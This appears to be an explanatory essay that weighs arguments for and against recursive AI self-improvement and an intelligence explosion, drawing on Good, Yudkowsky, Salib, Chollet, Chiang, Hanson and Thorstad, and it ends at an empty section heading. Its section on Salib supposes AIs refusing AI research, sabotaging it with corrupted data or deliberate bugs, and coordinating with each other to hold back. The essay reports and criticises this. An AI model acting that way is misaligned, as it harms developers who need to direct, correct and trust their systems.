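# Can an AI really improve itself? Doubts about recursive self-improvement and the replies

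## The claim that an AI could improve its own design

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which an AI improves AI systems, and the improved systems are better at making the next improvement. *What is recursive self-improvement?*, an article on AISafety.info, a website where specialists and volunteers answer questions about the risks of AI, describes an AI that does AI research as well as a human. It designs an AI that does the research as well as a genius, and that AI designs a still better one. The idea dates from the mid-twentieth century. Forecasts of how fast AI will advance often depend on it, as do many arguments about whether people could keep control of very capable AI. Some people doubt that any such loop is possible. Others accept that AI systems already help to build better ones, but doubt that this help will lead to anything dramatic.

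### Good's argument and what it leaves out

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its standard form. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. The argument then runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
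2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than humans can. If humans designed the ultraintelligent machine, it could design one better than itself.
4. The better machine would also be a better designer, and could design a machine better still, and so on.
5. Conclusion: there would be an "intelligence explosion", a rapid run of improvements that leaves human intelligence far behind.

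Good went almost directly from the remark about design to the conclusion, which he thought held "unquestionably". He left most of step 4 for the reader to supply. In his earlier version, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), the explosion begins with a machine that is simply "good enough" at design.

Suppose people only manage to build a machine that equals them. That machine could presumably build another equal, but as J. Storrs Hall pointed out in *Self-improving AI* (2007), it does not follow that either the humans or the machine could go on improving without limit. Good's argument avoids this problem by defining its first machine as already far ahead of us, but it gives no reason to think that people could design one.

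Even if we grant that machine, the steps establish only that each machine is better than the last, not how much better it is or how long each design takes. Suppose the first redesign makes the machine 10% better, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in this series designs a better one, as step 4 requires, but the series never gets more than about 21% above its starting point.

The time each design takes matters just as much. Suppose each machine is twice as good as the one before but takes twice as long to design, so that the first takes one year, the second two, and the third four. After $n$ designs, capability has grown $2^n$-fold and $2^n - 1$ years have passed, so capability grows linearly with time. If the design time instead halves at each step, infinitely many doublings fit into two years in theory, though physical limits would intervene. Good's conclusion therefore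 needs two more premises, that the gains do not shrink too fast and that the steps do not become too slow. Diminishing returns, the subject of the economist Robin Hanson's objection, could make either premise false.

### What seed AI added

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, argued in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) that a machine does not have to be ultraintelligent before its intelligence can help to build it. Most of the complexity of the human brain evolved before general intelligence did, so general intelligence had no part in shaping it. The designers of an AI could instead assemble a crude but complete mind early on and use whatever intelligence it had to help build the rest. Yudkowsky called this starting point a seed AI, meaning an early AI designed to understand and rewrite its own design.

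In 2008 blog posts, Yudkowsky argued that an AI improving its own design would differ from ordinary progress. People have accumulated knowledge for thousands of years, and science has made them better at finding things out, but their neural circuitry has stayed the same. A seed AI that improved its own procedure for retrieving memories would then think with the better procedure, including when it planned its next rewrite.

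*Recursive Self-Improvement*, an entry in the LessWrong forum's wiki, quotes Yudkowsky's prediction that such a process would "either flatline or blow up". Steady growth at a human pace would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he thought very unlikely. But the middle ground may be wider than that. If each new design doubles a machine's capability but takes one and a half times as long as the one before, capability grows somewhat faster than a straight line. If each takes three times as long, it grows somewhat slower than a straight line. In both cases capability keeps rising without exploding. The prediction therefore depends on an assumption about real returns that does not follow from the idea of self-rewriting code.

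The idea distinguishes between improving once and improving the ability to improve. If engineers train a model to check its own answers, the model gets better at mathematics. That is a one-off gain unless the checking also makes the model better at devising the next improvement.

Compounding efficiency gains can be mistaken for recursive self-improvement. In November 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, told investors about its "compute multipliers", according to a transcript by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). These are techniques that let the company train an equally good model with less computing power. With a fourfold multiplier, a model that used to need 100 units of computing power needs 25, and a second fourfold multiplier would reduce that to about 6. Multipliers combine this way even if human engineers find them all without any AI. The process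 becomes recursive only if models that benefit from one multiplier find the next one sooner. Anthropic told investors that it expects Claude to discover multipliers entirely by itself, but that was a forecast in a pitch to sell shares.

### Three claims that need different evidence

An argument about whether AI can "improve itself" may be about any of these:

- AI helps to improve AI.
- The help compounds, because the improved AI contributes more to the next improvement than its predecessor did.
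- The compounding is explosive, so that capability races away from the human level within a short time.

It is now hard to deny that AI can help improve AI, but that is not evidence that the improvements compound. The University of Cambridge's announcement *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that already edit their own code, test the variants and keep the ones that perform better. It also explains how compounding can fail. The agent usually works against a fixed test, and once it has learned everything the test can distinguish, progress slows or stalls. The Cambridge researchers and their collaborators have a method for getting past this limit, but the limit shows that a real self-improvement loop can run for a while and then stop.

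One can also accept that AI improvements compound and still deny that they will lead to an intelligence explosion. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, sketches three futures. In the first, progress stalls. In the second, efficiency gains compound while humans still choose the research directions and judge the results. Anthropic thinks the evidence points to this one. In the third, AI systems build their successors without human direction. Even then, Anthropic expects the supply of compute, or the speed at which the AIs discover efficiencies, to determine the pace, so a fully automated loop could still be slow.

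AISafety.info's *Is recursive self-improvement possible?* names two sceptics, both of whose positions allow that an AI could make some improvements. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2017 that self-improving systems cannot achieve exponential progress in practice, which still leaves room for AI to help a good deal. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang compares AIs to compilers, the programs that turn source code into instructions for a machine. A compiler can help to produce a better compiler, but only up to a point.

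AISafety.info lists, but does not settle, three questions behind the dispute: whether an AI would need full access to its own code, whether and where returns diminish, and whether an AI would have any incentive to improve itself. It argues that the danger does not depend on endless recursion, because even fairly modest improvements might put an AI beyond human control. If so, refuting the intelligence explosion would not refute the safety worry. But modest improvements would have this effect only in a system already close to that threshold, and AISafety.info does not estimate how close any system is. It adds that self-improvement is only one route to a sudden jump in capability.

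### Nobody can read the weights

Yudkowsky's seed AI can inspect its own source code. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, and an enormous collection of numbers, called weights, determines their behaviour. Training sets the weights without anyone writing them by hand, and nobody can point to the part that retrieves memories the way a programmer could point to a function. This raises the doubt that such an AI has any design to rewrite.

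People who take self-improvement seriously mostly concede that neural networks may have trouble redesigning themselves. AISafety.info accepts that these systems may not count as seed AI at all, and the LessWrong entry lists neural networks among the architectures that would find self-improvement harder. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares an AI's grasp of its weights to our grasp of our own neurons. The supplement expects this to change. An AI might become able to understand and edit its own weights, or might work out how to build a more comprehensible kind of AI. Neither has happened yet.

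The better reply is that an AI can also improve the process that produces its weights. Most of that process is ordinary, readable code that defines the architecture (the layout of the network), runs the training, and collects and filters the data. An AI that can program can work on all of this code. Anthropic, for example, gives each new Claude model a task that requires no insight into any model's weights. Claude receives code that trains a small AI and is asked to make it run faster while still passing the same correctness checks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times faster. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and that it does not translate into faster training of real models.

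An AI could also improve what surrounds its weights without changing the weights themselves. AISafety.info credits this point to Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher who wrote the 2015 post *Self-improvement without self-modification*. An AI could become more capable in many ways without access to its whole codebase. It might modify only part of itself, or create sub-agents, which are separate systems that do some of its work. Similarly, nobody can solve a logic puzzle with thousands of variables in their head, but people have written programs that can solve many such puzzles, and people with those programs are far more capable than people without them.

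Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a working coding agent that improves its own design. The agent consists of a language model and a program that lets the model read files, edit them and run commands. It rewrites that program to do better on programming tasks. Among other changes, it added a step that checks proposed fixes, improved its tools for viewing and editing files, and began to generate several solutions and rank them. A human engineer would make the same kinds of changes, and they are improvements to the agent on any reasonable definition.

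So the objection succeeds, at least for now, against seed AI as Yudkowsky first described it, but not against the broader claim. Much current talk of recursive self-improvement is about the broader claim. Anthropic uses the term for an AI that can design and develop a new model as its successor without human help. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark puts the chance that an AI will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at 60% or more, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

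But this reply means that Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting a sudden take-off no longer automatically apply, because they were about a seed AI that edited itself in place. Such an AI would understand the change, make it, and immediately think with the result. An AI that does research on a successor has to guess at a promising change, train a model and measure the results, much as human researchers do. Each round takes compute and time, and the AI understands the new model's weights no better than people do. Automated research could still be very fast, but that needs a separate argument.

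### Would an AI have reason to improve itself?

A successor also gets its goals from its own training, and these may differ from the goals of the AI that built it. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, makes this the basis of a different kind of doubt. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, which he first drafted in 2023, grants that self-improvement may be technically possible and even easy. The trouble is that an AI capable of it would have reason to hold back. People worry about building an AI more capable than themselves because alignment, the task of making an AI pursue the goals its maker intends, is hard. An AI that builds a more capable AI has the same problem. (Salib uses words like "fear" as shorthand: all the argument needs is a system that acts as if it had such reasons.)

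Salib's example is an AI that makes paper clips and trains a more capable AI to do the same. If training rewards the new AI only for the clips it makes itself, the old AI has built a rival for the world's metal. Rewarding both for every clip that either makes doesn't solve the problem, because an AI can learn a goal that was only correlated with reward during training. The old AI may have come to care about bending metal into clips, while the new one may find that casting is more efficient and come to care about that instead.

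Salib cites an experiment in which training went wrong in this way. Researchers trained an AI to open chests in a virtual environment where keys were always scarcer than chests. When they moved it to one with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting every key it could, including keys it had no use for.

Salib argues that whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: recognising the risk, improving AI, and aligning the improved AI. He expects them in that order because most people can follow the argument for AI risk, only a few can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI that had just become able to improve itself would then see the danger but be unable to remove it, so Salib predicts a plateau at roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way". If alignment turned out to be the easy part,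 humans would probably solve it too, which would itself be good news.

An AI that refrains from improving itself achieves little if another goes ahead. Salib thinks AIs might coordinate better than humans because there would be few of them at first and they could show each other their code. The second advantage looks doubtful for neural networks. Code reveals an AI's intentions only if the other AI can interpret it, as Salib notes, and nobody can interpret the weights.

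A larger difficulty for Salib's argument is that humans currently decide whether to use AI to improve AI. Anthropic's staff assign research tasks to Claude, and a company can train the next model whatever the current one would prefer. Salib's argument is about AIs that pursue their own goals. He sets aside narrow systems that lack awareness of their situation and that humans use to improve AI, though he calls them a serious danger. For the incentive to slow down a company's research, the AI would have to refuse the work or sabotage it. Salib considers sabotage, such as corrupted data and deliberate bugs, but assuming that an AI would sabotage research is a much stronger assumption than assuming it would be reluctant to do it.

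Critics have also replied that many improvements do not involve a new agent with new goals. An AI could acquire better tools, train narrow models for particular jobs, run on faster chips, or run as more copies. Salib answers that copies can still be rivals. If an AI's goal is to maximise the metal that *it* bends, a perfect copy's goal is to maximise the metal that the copy bends. He thinks such goals are the likely default because training rewards an AI for what it does itself. Building better chips takes conspicuous physical work, and a mind that runs much faster might behave differently.

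These answers seem weaker than the main argument. An AI could limit the rivalry by giving each copy one task and deleting it afterwards, and it could get more hardware without building a chip factory. In the investor video that Willison transcribed, Anthropic says that Mythos adapted Claude to run on AMD's graphics chips in three days with almost no human help, and that Claude wrote or adapted nearly all of the low-level code. Adapting its models to a new type of chip used to take dozens of engineers months. The work let Anthropic run copies of Claude on another kind of chip without training a successor.

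## Chollet's objection and Yudkowsky's reply

While Salib doubts that an AI would want to improve itself, François Chollet doubts that it would get very far if it did. Chollet, who created Keras, a popular software library for building neural networks, published an essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" in 2017. Yudkowsky answered it almost passage by passage that December in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. He was trying to show only that Chollet's arguments do not rule out an explosion, which is much easier than proving that one will happen. Even if his reply succeeds, it does not give us a reason to expect an explosion.

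### No free lunch

Chollet first argued that there is no such thing as general intelligence, so an AI cannot keep gaining more of it. He relied on the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method does better than random chance when averaged over every possible problem, with each counted equally. Whatever a method gains on some problems, it loses on others. In Chollet's view, an octopus's intelligence is specialised for being an octopus, just as ours is specialised for being human.

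Coin flips illustrate what the theorem assumes. Suppose every possible sequence of 1,001 flips is equally likely. Only two of them begin with 1,000 heads, and one of those ends with another head and the other with a tail. So after 1,000 heads in a row, the chance of another head is still 50%, and no method of prediction can do better. But anyone who saw a real coin land heads 1,000 times in a row would bet on heads.

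Yudkowsky compared this with a rule named after the mathematician Laplace. The rule assumes only that the coin has some fixed chance of landing heads, and that every value of that chance is equally likely to begin with. After $M$ heads and $N$ tails, the probability that the next flip is heads is

$$\frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

This gives 5/6 after four heads and no tails, and about 99.9% after 1,000 heads. If the coin lands heads 73% of the time, the rule gets close to that figure within a couple of hundred flips. It would do equally well with a coin that lands heads 7% of the time, and it loses very little accuracy with a fair coin, so it is more general than a rule that always predicts 73%. A person is more general still, because they would soon spot the repetition in the sequence HTTHTTHTT, while Laplace's rule settles on a one-in-three chance of heads for every flip.

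Some methods are therefore more general than others in a world with patterns, like ours. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) formally proves a similar point, that if simpler worlds are more likely, some search methods beat others on average, as long as there are enough options to search through. The proof does not guarantee a big advantage, so it leaves open how far beyond human generality a machine could go.

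I think Yudkowsky clearly wins this exchange.

The theorem applies equally to humans and octopuses, yet only humans have walked on the Moon. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial and was annoyed to see it used to argue for limits on AI. An intelligence explosion requires an AI that is very good at AI research, not one that is good at every possible problem, and the theorem does not limit how good a method can be at one kind of problem.

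Chollet's later paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) repeats the theorem but leaves open how general human intelligence is. Human intelligence may be universal, or it may be broad but cover little beyond the tasks humans care about. AI research is one of those tasks, so neither answer rules out a machine that does it better than we do.

### Clever people and clever chimpanzees

Chollet argued that if brainpower were what limits achievement, people with exceptionally high IQs would achieve exceptional things, and mostly they don't. He returned to this in a 2019 AI Podcast interview, *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*. In his account, Einstein achieved what he did because he was a genius who met a big problem at the right time. Otherwise he might have remained a patent clerk, and Chollet suspects that many equally gifted people are in that position today. A gifted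 person born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read. On this view, intelligence comes from a brain, a body and an environment together, so if only the brain improves, something else becomes the bottleneck.

Yudkowsky replied that differences among humans are weak evidence of what is possible. All humans have nearly the same design, and Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than other people's. The cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets, but it would be a mistake to infer from this that no human could reach the Moon.

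This does refute the inference from the limits of human geniuses to a general ceiling on what intelligence can achieve. But the chimpanzee comparison does not isolate the effect of a better brain. People 10,000 years ago had much the same brains as we do, and they could not reach the Moon either. Much of the gap between us and chimpanzees consists of accumulated knowledge and tools, which Chollet emphasises. The brain still matters, since a chimpanzee brought up among engineers does not become an engineer. And an AI trained on a large share of what people have written can draw on much of that accumulated knowledge, unlike Chollet's prehistoric genius.

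The remaining question is how much extra thinking would help if nothing else sped up. Chollet claimed that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky found this startling, and imagined AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster but whose computers are no faster than before. He guessed that progress might speed up by a factor of only 50, because they would have to make do with smaller experiments. On that guess, 95% of the extra speed could go to waste, but progress would still be 50 times faster without any improvement in the computers. Measured speed-ups are far smaller. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's benchmark scores recently rose about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI.

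### One mind against a civilisation

Chollet argued that no individual human can build an AI more intelligent than a human, though billions of people may eventually do so together, using books, computers and centuries of mathematics. He concluded that an AI would likewise contribute to civilisation's work on AI but could not design one more intelligent than itself.

Yudkowsky's main counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that plays the board game Go. People had built up their knowledge of Go over centuries, and even a very talented person reinventing it alone would lose to a professional. AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself, without the large collection of human games that DeepMind's earlier program, AlphaGo, had started from. Within three days it was far better than any human. So a single system can overtake what a civilisation has learned about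 a problem, and Yudkowsky asked why designing AI should be an exception.

There are good reasons why it might be. The rules of Go are complete and exact, so a computer can simulate a game perfectly and quickly. Every game also ends with a clear result, which the program can use to make its moves more or less likely in future. An AI researcher with an idea for a better training method has neither advantage. Nobody has a rule for scoring whether a research direction is worth pursuing, and testing the idea means training a model, which takes compute and time. The result may be noisy, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

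Some parts of AI research do resemble Go. Anthropic's task of speeding up training code has a clear score and a quick test, and Claude does extremely well on it. Chollet similarly attributes the success of coding agents largely to rewards that a computer can check, such as whether a program passes its tests, according to Summify's *François Chollet*, a machine-written summary of an interview he gave in March 2026. We should therefore expect AI to overtake people first at the research tasks that are easiest to score. How much that speeds up AI research overall depends on how much of the work consists of other tasks.

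AlphaGo Zero is also not an example of recursive self-improvement. It got better at playing Go but not at designing Go programs, and DeepMind's engineers had written the learning algorithm. Yudkowsky acknowledged that nothing like a seed AI was involved. The case does show how quickly a capability can grow, which is what he used it for.

Another weakness of Chollet's argument is that it compares one AI with all of civilisation. An AI could build on civilisation's work by reading the same papers and using the same software as human researchers, and a company could run thousands of copies of it. The relevant comparison is between those copies and the few thousand people who do the same work now. Yudkowsky made part of this point when he wrote that it matters little whether we describe a system as one agent or a hundred.

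### Science as a self-improving system

Chollet's last argument is his best. Science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments, computers and means of communication, which help scientists make more discoveries. If such loops led to explosive growth, scientific progress should have exploded. Yet Chollet judged that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, and that mathematics was moving no faster than in 1920. Elsewhere in the AI Podcast interview, he added that the resources science consumes have grown exponentially in the meantime. In his view, exponentially growing effort has produced only linear progress.

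Yudkowsky replied that a graph of world economic output refutes Chollet's general claim that no complex real-world system grows by a constant factor at each step. The world economy has done roughly that for a long time, and when one input runs short, people find ways around it. But Yudkowsky largely conceded the point about science, writing "I broadly agree with respect to recent history" and blaming human bureaucracies for the slowdown.

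Economic growth does not refute Chollet's claim that discoveries take increasing effort. Suppose that scientists make one major discovery per decade, that each discovery doubles what a worker can produce, and that each takes twice as many scientists as the last. Output then grows exponentially, as Yudkowsky says, even though discoveries arrive at a steady rate and require ever more effort, as Chollet says. Both can be right, and a graph of output would not show the rising effort. The example also creates a problem for Chollet, because what people can do with discoveries can grow exponentially even when the number of discoveries grows linearly.

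It helps to look at why science gets harder, because only some of the reasons would apply to AI. Chollet mentioned several in the interview:

- Scientists make the easy discoveries first. This would hold for AI researchers too.
- New experiments need more expensive equipment, because people have already run the cheap ones. In AI research the equipment is mostly compute, so this probably carries over as well.
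- Newcomers have to learn more before they can contribute. This matters much less for an AI, because a company can copy a trained model, whereas every human has to start from scratch.
- Researchers find it harder to keep up with one another. AIs might share information faster than people do, but large numbers of them could still duplicate work or get in each other's way.

Yudkowsky's appeal to bureaucracy covers only the last of these, and he gave little evidence for it. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, a more recent essay, agrees with Chollet on the outcome. It predicts that AI will improve greatly over the next few years, but that friction in the process will keep progress closer to linear than exponential.

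But science has not changed scientists' brains, as Yudkowsky pointed out in 2008, and the number of scientists has grown because populations and budgets have. In a self-improvement loop, each advance would supply better researchers, or more of them for the same money. Whether this would outpace the rising cost of discoveries depends on the size of each effect, which the history of science cannot settle. Chollet said in the interview that his argument was "not like a mathematical proof of anything", which is a fair description but a much weaker claim than the "impossibility" in his title.

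### Chiang's compilers

Ted Chiang's essay "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter" appeared in *The New Yorker* on 31 March 2021. Like Chollet, Chiang places recursive self-improvement at the level of human civilisation as a whole, a view that Jetse de Vries, in *Until Its Time Comes*, mostly accepts while rejecting the essay's conclusion. The comparison with compilers gives the doubt a concrete form, because a compiler is itself a program and can therefore translate its own source code. Suppose programmers write the source code for a new compiler that produces much faster programs:

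1. They translate it with their old compiler. The resulting program runs slowly, because the old compiler produced it, but the programs *it* produces are fast.
2. They use this program to translate the same source code again. Now they have a compiler that runs fast and produces fast programs.
3. They repeat the step, and get the same compiler back.

The compiler has improved itself exactly once, because its source code determines which optimisations it can make, and translating that code adds no new ones.

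Yudkowsky discussed self-optimising compilers in 2008, in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, and accepted that they stop improving. He compared them to someone who earns $100,000 a year, buys a single $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the $500. Their total earnings still grow in a straight line, only slightly more steeply. To get exponential growth, they would have to keep reinvesting the payments. If they reinvested 80% at 5% interest, the investment would grow by 4% a year.

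Unlike a compiler, an AI that can program can change its own source code, as Sakana AI's agent did, and add something no earlier version contained. The blogger cowtrix, in *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, points to compute as another difference. A compiler on a faster computer produces the same code sooner, while an AI with more compute can train a larger model or spend longer on a problem, and may get a better answer.

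Neither difference guarantees that the gains continue. Yudkowsky proposed a test: imagine giving a process a large boost from outside, and ask how much faster it would then improve. He guessed that computers from ten years in the future would barely help Intel's engineers to design chips, because the engineers were not limited by computing power. (A commenter objected that chip design depends heavily on simulation.) If the engineers were software running on the chips they designed, chips 64 times faster would make them work 64 times faster. Today's AI research lies between these cases, since AI does part of the work and people do the rest.

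Even an AI that can edit its own code can also run out of improvements it is able to find, which leaves it in the same position as the compiler. Yudkowsky accepted this too, writing in the comments below his post that most AIs would not take off and that such a loop could stall "for a billion years". Chiang's comparison describes one way self-improvement can end, but it would support his conclusion only if every AI had a similarly small stock of improvements within reach, and the behaviour of compilers is no evidence of that.

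### What Chollet holds in 2026

In 2017 Chollet wrote that there is "no such thing as 'general' intelligence", but he now talks about general intelligence quite differently. In 2026 he launched ARC-AGI-3, a test in which AI agents have to work out simple video games without instructions. He told Fast Company Middle East, in *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*, that the models of the time got lost in unfamiliar games, whereas "a human is generally intelligent" and works things out on the fly. The two statements are compatible if the earlier one meant success at every possible problem and the later one means the ability to handle new situations in our world. But Yudkowsky was defending the later meaning with his coin flips.

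Summify reports that Chollet now expects artificial general intelligence by about 2030, and thinks its code might run to fewer than 10,000 lines, working on a large store of knowledge. His company Ndea is trying to replace neural networks with short symbolic programs that explain the data. He gives this approach a 10–15% chance of success. Summify also reports that Ndea prioritizes recursive self-improvement and wants to remove humans from the improvement cycle. If the approach worked, it would weaken the objection that an AI has no readable design to rewrite, since a person could read a program of 10,000 lines.

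Ndea's stated aim is hard to reconcile with the view that science can only advance slowly. In *Ndea*, its profile on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator, the company promises "unprecedented scientific progress" and describes its plan as a factory for rapid scientific advancement. But a company profile is an advertisement, and faster progress need not be explosive. Chollet could consistently believe both that AI will improve itself and that bottlenecks will prevent runaway improvement. Neither the Fast Company interview nor Summify's summary contains a withdrawal or restatement of the 2017 argument, so it is unclear whether he still thinks an explosion is impossible, though he evidently thinks a self-improving AI is worth trying to build.

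## Hanson's objection and the arithmetic of bottlenecks

The economist Robin Hanson accepts that AI will help improve AI and that superintelligent machines will eventually exist, but he denies that one project could improve its AI so much faster than everyone else that it overtook the rest of the world. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in late 2008 on the blog they then shared, and MIRI later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

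### One project against the world economy

Hanson started with an imaginary company, UberTool. Some tools help people make other tools, which then help improve the first ones. UberTool finds a set of tools that are unusually good at improving each other, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only once it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

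The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had picked the right technology and understood it long before most people did. But the tools did not make his team radically more productive, even at improving tools, and he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

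Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He argued that the key factor is how quickly a competitor can use its output in its next round of work or to change its own structure. A computer mouse barely changes the brain of the person designing the next tool.

After a live follow-up debate in 2011, Hanson wrote in *Debating Yudkowsky* that the dispute depended on how big the undiscovered insights into building a mind are. If some are huge, the first AI to use one might find the next before anyone else caught up. Hanson thought this unlikely, because research on innovation finds that most of the value comes from many small improvements. In a 2016 conversation with Open Philanthropy, he gave the example of Google, whose software advances gave it a large advantage in its own industry but a small one relative to the world economy. Hanson expects intelligence to be similarly fragmented,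 so that an insight in one area would not help an AI in every area.

Hanson also argues from history in *Foom Debate, Again*. He grants that AIs able to redesign their own minds would be new, but points out that although dozens of factors have affected growth over the last few million years, growth has jumped suddenly and lastingly only three times, with humans, farming and industry. This is a reason to start out sceptical, though we can't infer much about a fourth case from three, and Hanson himself calls the evidence weak.

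Yudkowsky gave his fullest answer in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He argued that the key quantity is the return on reinvested thinking, meaning how much more thinking an AI can do after using its current abilities to get better algorithms, faster chips or more hardware. His example was the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led, on average, to $k$ new ones, so the reaction would die out with $k$ below 1 and grow with $k$ above 1. At a $k$ of 1.0006, the reactor doubled its output every two minutes. Growth was this slow because the reaction relied on a small share of neutrons that arrive late. Without them, the same $k$ would have doubled the output every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends heavily on the delay between generations as well as on $k$.

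In Yudkowsky's account, AI self-improvement would fizzle out if returns were low, gradually speed up the whole economy if they were slightly higher (roughly Hanson's view, he thought), and cause an intelligence explosion if they were very high. He expected high returns partly because of human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains did not become drastically harder to produce. That is some evidence about brains, but we can't infer from it how much research it takes to find a better AI design.

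Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that sharing matters. Yudkowsky pointed out that China's economy was growing faster than Australia's because it could import knowledge that others had produced, whereas chimpanzees could not import human genes. AI companies currently look more like countries than like species. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed models by four months.

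The value of a four-month lead depends on the pace of progress. The leader is 26% more capable than its rivals if capability doubles every year, but 16 times as capable if it doubles every month. Hanson's doubt that a single project could pull far ahead therefore depends on how strongly improvements compound. High enough returns would produce a runaway leader even if ideas leaked within months.

By September 2021, Yudkowsky thought events had gone even further in his direction than he had argued. In the chat published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he said that surprisingly simple architectures had begun to generalise and improved quickly with more compute. He added that this made it easier to imagine AI passing human level without recursive self-improvement and remaining below superintelligence for a while.

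The result seems mixed to me for both of them. General-purpose systems needed much less specialised tool-building than Hanson expected. But they improved largely through more compute and huge amounts of text, which fits Hanson's 2011 claim that superintelligences would owe their abilities mainly to "vast mental content and computational resources".

### Ideas get harder to find

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, questions whether returns could stay high. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The first fish are easy to catch, and the ones that remain are deeper and warier.

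The pattern is common. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, held from 1971 to 2014 even though research productivity fell eighteen-fold, because the industry put far more labour and money into research.

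Thorstad argues that AI researchers would also face the fishing-out effect, because it comes from the problem rather than from who works on it. This is probably right, but in a self-improvement loop, discoveries also increase the supply of research.

### When a loop speeds up

A simple model includes both effects. Let $A$ be the quality of AI software and $R$ all the research effort spent on it so far, with

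$$A = R^r$$

The exponent $r$ is the returns to research: each doubling of $R$ doubles $A$ $r$ times. Let the effort per month grow as $A^a$. If researchers' labour is the only input and AIs supply all of it, $a$ is 1, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. If scarce compute also matters, $a$ is lower. Then:

1. To double $A$, $R$ has to grow by a factor of $2^{1/r}$. Each doubling of $A$ therefore costs $2^{1/r}$ times as much effort as the one before.
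2. Since $A$ has doubled in the meantime, the researchers now supply $2^a$ times as much effort per month.
3. So each doubling takes $2^{1/r-a}$ times as long as the one before.

Doublings get shorter if $r \times a$ is greater than 1 and longer if it is less than 1. The values below are illustrative, and the first doubling takes 12 months in each case.

| $r$ | $a$ | Months per doubling | Result |
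|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 … | Speeds up, with all the doublings adding up to about 41 months |
| 0.5 | 1 | 12, 24, 48, 96 … | Slows down |
| 2 | 0.5 | 12, 12, 12, 12 … | Steady exponential growth |

Ideas get harder to find in all three cases. In the first, every doubling takes 41% more effort than the last, but progress still accelerates because the supply of effort doubles. So diminishing returns alone don't rule out an explosion.

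Moore's law illustrates this. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times from 1971 to 2014, while research effort rose about eighteen-fold, or roughly four doublings. That implies an $r$ of about 5, far above the threshold. People still did most of the design work, as in Yudkowsky's Intel example, so chip research did not explode.

Thorstad's better argument is that returns may not stay at their current level. World population grew faster than exponentially for much of the twentieth century, and a well-known 1960 model projected that it would become infinite by 2026, but growth slowed. Similarly, even if $r$ is above 1 today, it may not be after ten more doublings.

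Chan and colleagues rely on estimates of $r$ for AI that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made in 2025 from historical data. The central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields of AI research, with substantial uncertainty around each. If $a$ is 1, each doubling would take between 11% and 28% less time than the last. Chan and colleagues calculate that if $r$ stayed at these levels and nothing else slowed progress, its pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation.

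This conclusion is fragile. The research organisation Forethought points out in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) that some algorithmic advances work better in larger training runs. Past software progress may therefore have depended on growing compute, which would hardly grow during a rapid software explosion. Forethought thinks this could plausibly halve $r$. Halving the estimates above gives 0.6 to 0.95, all below the threshold.

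### Work that only people can do

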